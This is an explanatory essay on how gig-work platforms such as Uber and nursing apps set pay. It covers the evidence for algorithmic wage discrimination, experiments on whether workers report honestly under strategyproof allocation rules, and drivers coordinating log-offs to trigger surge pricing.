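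*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses records that UK drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law, covering 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it began to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

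In the following year, average pay per hour logged in fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and it took a larger share of expensive trips. Of 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of the new pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. The drivers had also volunteered their data. Uber told TaxiPoint that it did "not recognise the figures in this report". It said that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that all drivers received a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber had earned.

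The study didn't test for a ratchet effect, and its findings on acceptance rates point slightly the other way. Drivers whose pay held up or rose had accepted somewhat more of their offers than those whose pay fell. However, the study measured pay per hour, and drivers who refuse many trips spend more time waiting, which could hide better offers. The researchers also trained a model on 2023 trips, using facts such as length and time of day, which explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. That leaves limited room for adjustments to individual drivers, though easily enough for a cut of a few per cent for those who rarely refuse.

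Kala (2026), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, comes closer to a test. Uber introduced its new fares at different times in different American markets, so Kala could compare drivers in markets that had switched with drivers in markets that hadn't. Earnings per trip fell after the switch and varied more from driver to driver. In a preliminary draft covering 647 drivers, Kala finds that earnings per trip fell most for drivers who rarely refused a trip, as the ratchet effect predicts. The link with refusals is statistically weak, though, and it has another possible explanation. The same change let drivers see the fare and destination before accepting, so choosy drivers could pick out the better trips. Their earnings per trip would have fallen less even if Uber had made everyone identical offers. The data include only completed trips, so Kala can't separate the two explanations.

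A simpler test is to compare the offers. WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother's jobs paid slightly more. A comparison of just two drivers can't show why the pay differed.

### Suggested bids for nursing shifts

ShiftKey, the nursing app where workers bid for shifts by naming their lowest rate, could easily build a ratchet. AI Now Institute's *Uber For Nursing Part II Appendix C Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026) describes a worker, Aisha. The app sometimes recommends that she bid $23.25 and sometimes $25.58. If she bids too often, it tells her she must take the facility's default rate. She doesn't know what data the app uses or why some colleagues earn more for certain shifts.

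Wells and Spilda suggest that apps may base pay on what a nurse accepted before, how often she bids, or how much debt she has. Their interviews can't test this, because the workers saw only their own offers. The recommended bids could vary simply because facilities pay different rates. The companies tell workers that the apps give them freedom and flexibility, but ShiftMed, another of the apps, has advertised software to hospitals as sending work to "the lowest-cost workforce".

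### Drivers who named their own price

A California law that sought to make many gig workers employees took effect on 1 January 2020. Later that month, Uber began letting some drivers in the state openly declare a price by setting their own fares, partly to support its argument that they were independent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares* (2020).

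Uber began testing driver-set fares at airports in Sacramento, Palm Springs and Santa Barbara. Michigan Public (2020) reported that drivers could raise the fare in steps of 10%, up to five times the base rate, and that Uber matched riders with the lowest fare. Drivers who asked for more got customers as demand rose, according to TechSpot's *Uber testing new feature that lets California drivers set their own fares*. Uber then extended the feature to larger cities. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Will Now Allow Drivers in California to Set Their Own Rates* reports that drivers who wanted the normal fare could leave "Auto-Pricing" on.

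This was close to a first-price auction. Drivers knew what they had asked for, so they could see whether they got it, but they had a reason to ask for more than their minimum.

Drivers could also see where passengers were going and refuse trips without a penalty. Uber told the San Francisco Chronicle that a third of its California drivers refused more than 80% of their requests (Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*). Uber also reported that rider cancellations had risen by 117% over the year and pick-up times by 56%. These are Uber's own figures, and they cover several changes at once and much of the first year of the pandemic.

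If the 80% of riders who declined marked-up fares would all have paid the normal fare, a driver would need to charge five times that fare to earn as much per request. A driver could still benefit from a smaller markup, because a declined request takes little time or fuel.

Uber removed the multipliers in April 2021, saying it wanted to make rides more reliable and get drivers more requests. It also had less legal need for them, because in November 2020 California voters had passed Proposition 22, which let the company treat drivers as contractors.

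In May 2021, Uber openly began using drivers' refusals against them. Drivers could see a trip's fare, destination and distance before accepting it only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Cancelling counted as refusing, and going offline didn't reset the count. The rule affected what drivers knew rather than their rate of pay. It gave them the opposite incentive to the ratchet, because a driver who had accepted four of the last ten had a reason to take a bad trip to get the details back. There is no public evidence that Uber used the multipliers themselves to set anyone's later pay.

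### Refusing in self-defence

If allocators reuse workers' answers, workers have a good argument for not answering honestly. Kala's model, which resembles the example above, implies that drivers can raise their pay by refusing some good offers early. On this view, a driver who turns down 12 is bargaining, as any seller might, and a company that hides what the passenger paid has no special claim to know the driver's lowest price.

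The practical weakness of refusing as a defence is that the driver loses the trip at once, while the better offer may never come. In the first version of the example, if a refusal might raise tomorrow's offer to 16 but otherwise leaves it at 12, refusing pays only if the chance of the increase is above 50%. Many drivers doubt that their chances are good. Those who worked with Binns and colleagues thought that new recruits would accept poorly paid jobs, and one described accepting trips for fear that the app would stop sending any.

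The argument is also weaker when pay is fixed and workers compete for the same shifts. In the Friday and Saturday example, the worker who hid Friday gained 1, the two honest colleagues lost 0.5 each, and the allocator lost nothing.

### Published rules, audits, deletion and competition

Designers of allocation systems reply that an allocator can make its promises believable. The simplest way is to publish a rule that workers can check. In 2021, Uber told drivers that a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco paid $1.65, plus about 29 cents a minute and 68 cents a mile, or $14.33 in all. Surge pay aside, a driver could check the fare after every trip, and past refusals couldn't change it. Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) says that fares no longer depend on fixed time and distance rates alone. It lists factors such as the time to the pickup and demand at the destination,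 but a driver can't recalculate a fare from this information.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber could keep trade secrets but had to explain which factors it used in its decisions and how much weight each had (Computer Weekly). The Platform Work Directive will add further rights to information in the EU. Dubal doubts that such rights are enough, because the systems keep changing and workers have little power to act on what they learn. She proposes a ban that workers couldn't sign away. The effect of a ban is hard to predict. In the example, a company that had to offer everyone the same pay might choose 10 instead of 16, and the expensive drivers would then get no work.

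Audits can help when workers can't check a rule themselves. But Binns and colleagues depended on a campaign group that sometimes needed lawyers and complaints to regulators to get the records. They also couldn't calculate Uber's share for about a year of trips, because one field in the records had stopped showing the passenger's fare.

An allocator could also promise to delete workers' reports once it has filled the shifts. This would work better for losing asks and refusals than for accepted pay, which employers have to keep on record. If a worker is paid what they asked for, the payroll shows the ask. But if a worker who asked for 10 receives a critical payment of 12, the payroll shows only the 12, so the employer could delete the 10, which would otherwise let it offer less.

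Competition limits the damage even without a promise from the company. If a rival app pays everyone 14 for the same trip, the company in the example can't get a driver for 10 tomorrow, whatever it has learned. This protection depends on the rival having enough work, since a driver who would otherwise be waiting unpaid may take less than 14.

### Data that could settle the question

Uber's denial is specific enough to test, but testing it requires a record of every offer, including the ones drivers refused. The record would have to include each driver's past answers, their distance from the pickup, and the order in which drivers received the offer. The trip records that cities such as New York and Chicago publish cover only completed trips.

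Researchers could compare what drivers with different histories were offered for the same trip at the same moment. It would be stronger to randomly choose some volunteers to refuse more trips for a few weeks, then compare their later offers with the other volunteers'. If fares for similar trips vary by about $3 for other reasons, researchers would need roughly 560 offers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 50 cents. They would need more if each driver's offers tend to be alike.

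If the volunteers who refused were later offered more for similar trips, that would be a ratchet in pay. If their fares stayed the same but they saw fewer cheap trips, the company would be using their answers to decide who gets which work. If neither changed, refusing a trip worth taking would cost the driver money. Uber could answer the question sooner by giving its records to an independent auditor.

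A retailer could run a similar check without looking at pay. It could test whether staff who declared themselves always available got more late nights and short shifts per hour worked than staff who listed limits.

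## Whether workers behave as the theory assumes

Workers may declare their availability falsely even when the allocation system works exactly as promised. The theory assumes that workers realise honesty is their best choice and that each decides alone. Most of the evidence on the first assumption comes from students, parents and university applicants, who rank prizes or places much as workers might rank shifts.

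### When honesty isn't obviously best

In a Vickrey auction for one job, a worker with a cost of 10 does best to ask for 10, but they have to think through several cases to see why. If they ask for 15 instead, the result is the same when every colleague asks for more than 15, since they win at the same pay, and when any colleague asks for less than 10, since they lose anyway. The higher ask matters only when the lowest competing ask is between 10 and 15, and then it loses them a job that would have paid more than their cost. A worker who doesn't separate these cases may notice only that asking for 15 could bring a well-paid job, while asking for 10 could bring nothing.

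Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy obviously dominant if, wherever it first departs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A rule is obviously strategyproof if everyone has such a strategy. The falling-wage auction in the previous section passes this test. If a worker with a cost of 10 leaves when the wage is 14, they get nothing, and if they stay and plan to leave at 10, they can't do worse. Picking shifts in turn also passes, because workers get whatever they pick.

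Li proves that an allocator can run only these rules if every promise it makes to a worker is one that the worker could catch it breaking. A nurse who picks Saturday from the shifts still open sees at once whether she gets it, whereas one who submits a ranked form has to trust that the manager processed all the forms in the right order.

Li tested the idea on 144 people at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four for prizes of up to $1.25. In one version, everyone submitted a ranked list and a computer gave out the prizes in order of priority. In the other, players took turns to pick. In both versions, players do best by ranking or picking prizes by value, and the result is the same if everyone does so. The games ended in a different result 36% of the time with lists and 7% of the time when players picked in turn. Li repeated the test with 404 people who played once for prizes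 of up to $15, and the figures were 40% and 8%. In the first experiment, 29% of the lists contained mistakes, although people only had to put four sums of money in order.

### Which simple choices help

Later experiments suggest that obvious strategyproofness is only part of the explanation. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reviews an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch on auctions in which the price rises and bidders drop out. Some participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run through them one price at a time. This auction isn't obviously strategyproof, but it removed about half of the difference in errors between ordinary sealed bids and live bidding. Live bidding alone removed only another 12%, which wasn't statistically significant, and the rest came from letting bidders see their rivals drop out. Watching the clock may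 have helped people compare neighbouring bids, or they may have learned from seeing their bids played out.

Whether a pick is final also matters. Zhang reports that Bó and Hakimov found 72% of people were honest when they ranked prizes on a list, 75% when they picked one prize at a time but could lose it and have to pick again, and 98% when every pick was final. The earlier *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) reports a similar pattern for a rule based on trading. Honesty reached 93% when people only had to make final picks. When they sometimes had to pass and plan ahead, they were no more honest than with ranked lists, even though the rule was obviously strategyproof.

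Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested the uniform rule, which gives people what they ask for, subject to a common cap or floor. Pairs of students shared 20 units, as two teaching assistants might share 20 hours of tutoring, and each student earned less the further their share was from their ideal amount. The table compares three versions.

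| Version | Requests for the true ideal amount | Pairs that reached the uniform rule's result |
|---|---|---|
| Each submits a request | 35% | 49% |
| Each also sees the other's provisional request until time runs out | 50% | 74% |
| Both start at 10 and move one unit at a time until someone stops | Not comparable | 44% |

In the third version, which is obviously strategyproof, 68% of individual decisions were consistent with honesty. But a pair often needed several correct decisions in a row, and one mistake could end the process too early. With a simple form, many false requests did no harm, because the uniform rule often gives a person the same amount for a range of requests.

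Scheduling software could easily show provisional requests. But the pairs in this experiment had little reason to mislead each other, and on a real rota the same display could help colleagues coordinate false reports.

### Applicants who turned down funding

People also misreport when far more is at stake. *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, studies applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which have used a strategyproof form of deferred acceptance since 2014. Some programmes offered both funded and unfunded places, and applicants ranked the two separately. The funding came with no conditions and nobody else would see the lists, so applicants had no obvious reason to prefer an unfunded place to a funded one in the same programme. The organisers had told them in several ways that honesty was their best strategy.

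In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5%) ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The true rate of misreporting was probably higher, because the researchers couldn't detect when an applicant ranked the wrong programme first. Surveys in the published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, indicate that other kinds of misreporting were common too.

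Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to make this mistake, so for many of them it changed nothing. But some applicants lost funding because of it. People may have believed that asking for less would improve their chances, as it does under many other systems. Some economists suggest instead that people avoid asking for things they expect to be refused because they dislike being disappointed. If so, a junior nurse who leaves the popular Saturday off her form may want it as much as anyone, and her manager could wrongly conclude that she doesn't.

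### Explaining the rule

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested whether a better explanation helps. Their 542 participants each competed with three computer players for four prizes. Some learned how to calculate the results, and 76% of those given the traditional description did a full calculation correctly at the first attempt. But that group scored only 56% on a test of whether they understood that honesty was best, compared with 54% for people who had learned almost nothing about the rule.

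Describing the rule as a menu worked better. In this description, the other players' lists determine which prizes a participant can have, and the participant gets whichever of these they ranked highest. This raised the average test score to 71%, but honest ranking rose only from 48% to 59%. People who scored above roughly 75 to 80% on the test generally ranked honestly 80 to 100% of the time, while the others did so about half the time. An employer could therefore explain its rule well and still have only some staff trust it enough to be honest.

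People who understand the rules don't always report honestly. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents and 216 students competed for places at imaginary schools and earned £55 for getting their favourite. Although 88% passed a quiz on the rules, only 26% of parents and 22% of students who faced deferred acceptance ranked the schools honestly. Parents were about as honest under two rules that aren't strategyproof.

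In this experiment, misreporting under deferred acceptance never helped anyone and rarely changed their assignment. It changed assignments more often under the other two rules. A strategyproof rule can therefore protect people from their own mistakes even if it doesn't make them report honestly.

It isn't clear who is most likely to misreport. A 2017 review, *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to expecting stronger competition, but Freer and colleagues found that people who did better on reasoning puzzles were less honest. None of these experiments involved workers declaring their availability for real shifts, and staff who fill in the same form every week may learn more than people who do so once.

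### When workers misreport together

A strategyproof rule stops workers from improving their own results by lying, but it doesn't stop them from improving a colleague's. Two workers can therefore both gain by lying for each other.

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested a rule of this kind. Two workers each tell a manager whether they are an expert or a beginner. Those who claim to be experts get high pay, and those who claim to be beginners get low pay. If only one claims to be an expert, that worker does all the delicate work, and otherwise they share it. A beginner's payoff is 2 if the colleague claims to be a beginner and 4 if the colleague claims to be an expert, whatever the beginner says. Honesty is therefore a best choice for each worker, but two beginners get 2 each if they are both honest and 4 each if they both lie.

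In the experiment, beginners chose the option that meant "expert" about 80% of the time when the choices had neutral labels such as "Option A", but only 35% of the time when they had to type "I am an expert". So an employer might get more honest answers by asking staff to write "I can't work on Fridays" than by letting them leave a box blank. However, participants couldn't talk to each other and changed partners every round, and close colleagues might lie for each other more readily than strangers.

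If a rule is obviously strategyproof, no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. The first member to misreport doesn't gain, because the worst result they could get by being honest is at least as good as the best they could get by misreporting, whatever the others do later. Li notes that top trading cycles also has this property when each person trades a single item, although it isn't obviously strategyproof for three or more people.

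This protection is weaker if workers can pay each other or hand over shifts afterwards.

| Rule | Can all members of a group gain by misreporting? | What a side deal makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Picking shifts in order of seniority | No | A senior worker picks a shift for a junior in return for a favour |
| Priority matching, with one shift each | No | A worker claims a day when they are busy and gives the shift to a friend |
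| Vickrey auction for one job | No | The losers ask for more and share the winner's extra pay |
| Uniform rule | No | A worker asks for extra hours and passes them on |
| The expert-or-beginner rule | Yes | Workers don't need one |
| Pay that rises when few workers are available | Yes | Workers don't need one |

In the earlier example of the uniform rule, three workers who wanted 5, 12 and 20 hours shared 30 hours and got 5, 12 and 13. If the first worker asks for 13, all three get 10. The first can then pass 5 hours to the third, who ends up with 15, while the second gets 2 fewer than before. An employer could ban handovers to prevent this, but that would also stop staff from resolving genuine scheduling conflicts. Credits instead let each worker secure a minimum number of the days they want, even if all their colleagues conspire.

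Groups also have to notice that they can gain. Bredereck and colleagues prove that finding out whether any group of teams can manipulate a scheduling poll is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection in practice, because checking one particular group is usually easy, and workers can check the group of friends they already have.

In their example, three teams choose between 9am and 10am. If the third team hides its availability at 10am, the meeting will be at 9am, and no team can increase its share of the attendees by acting alone. But if the first two teams both hide their availability at 9am, the meeting moves to 10am, and their shares rise from a third and a sixth to a half each.

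Groups can also agree to be honest. The three workers in the Friday and Saturday example would all gain by agreeing to declare Friday, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing drivers can cause a shortage by logging off together, then return when the fare rises. Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from an online drivers' forum. A 2017 press release from the University of Warwick quotes one driver telling others to "stay logged off until surge". Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes the researchers as saying that drivers used the forum to share stories and gain support, which created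 "an urge to act".

The posts show that drivers tried to organise log-offs, but not how many took part or how often the fare rose. A driver also has a reason to stay online while encouraging others to log off.

*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) models this temptation with two drivers. Suppose the ordinary fare is 10 and the surge can add up to 5, depending on how many more customers there are than drivers online. A driver who has logged off can come back in time to charge the higher fare, but one who stayed online gets the first customer. The table shows what each driver earns on average if the number of customers doesn't depend on the fare.

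| Average number of customers | Both stay on | One logs off: that driver / the other | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.00 | 2.17 / 10.83 | 9.00 |
| 1.6 | 8.00 | 7.13 / 11.88 | 12.00 |
| 1.8 | 9.00 | 9.78 / 12.22 | 13.50 |

With 1.2 customers, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each driver does better by staying logged on whatever the other does. With 1.6, a driver does better by logging off only if the other does too, so the drivers have to trust each other. With 1.8, each driver does better by logging off whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. If higher fares put customers off, logging off is worthwhile in fewer cases. Log-offs should therefore be most common where demand is high and passengers have few alternatives, such as at an airport late in the evening.

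Schröder and colleagues also collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas over less than four weeks in 2019. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, where news reports had already described drivers logging off together, fares jumped repeatedly in the evening, and the jumps didn't follow the number of plane seats arriving. The researchers found similar patterns elsewhere, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

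The researchers consider deliberate shortages a likely explanation but acknowledge that the prices don't prove it. They couldn't see how many drivers were online, and the number of seats on arriving planes is only a rough guide to how many people want a car. They also couldn't detect failed attempts, because a log-off that doesn't raise the fare doesn't show up in the prices. So nobody outside the companies can say how often log-offs succeed. Uber could find out by checking whether groups of drivers went offline just before a surge and came back just after it began.

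### Bargaining or manipulation

The Warwick researchers describe log-offs both as a way for drivers to regain control and as gaming the system. On the first view, a log-off is a form of collective bargaining. The company sets fares without negotiating, and a driver who refuses work alone loses the trip to someone else. By stopping together, drivers gain some of the power that employees have when they strike. They don't owe the company their time, and going offline isn't a lie, since it only means that they aren't taking trips. Coordinated refusals also protect drivers against the ratchet effect better than individual ones, because the company can't just offer the trip to the next driver.

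The other view is that a log-off manipulates the price. A surge is supposed to be a sign to passengers and other drivers that cars are scarce, but here the cars are parked nearby with drivers ready to work. In the example with 1.2 customers, the two drivers together earn 18 instead of 12, and the extra 6 comes from passengers. Some people may miss a train or wait in the cold, and drivers elsewhere may cross the city for a surge that ends before they arrive. Strikes hurt the public too, but strikers usually announce what they want and stop when they get an agreement. A log-off to trigger a surge works best if the company doesn't notice it, and the ordinary fare stays the same afterwards.

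The bargaining view is more convincing when drivers announce a stoppage and demand better pay than when they hide in a car park for ten minutes to raise one passenger's fare. But the law makes open bargaining difficult for many drivers. American labour law protects employees who stop work together, but generally not independent contractors, and contractors who agree on prices can break competition law. A company that treats its drivers as independent businesses therefore has a weaker complaint when they look for other ways to raise their pay, although passengers still have to pay more.
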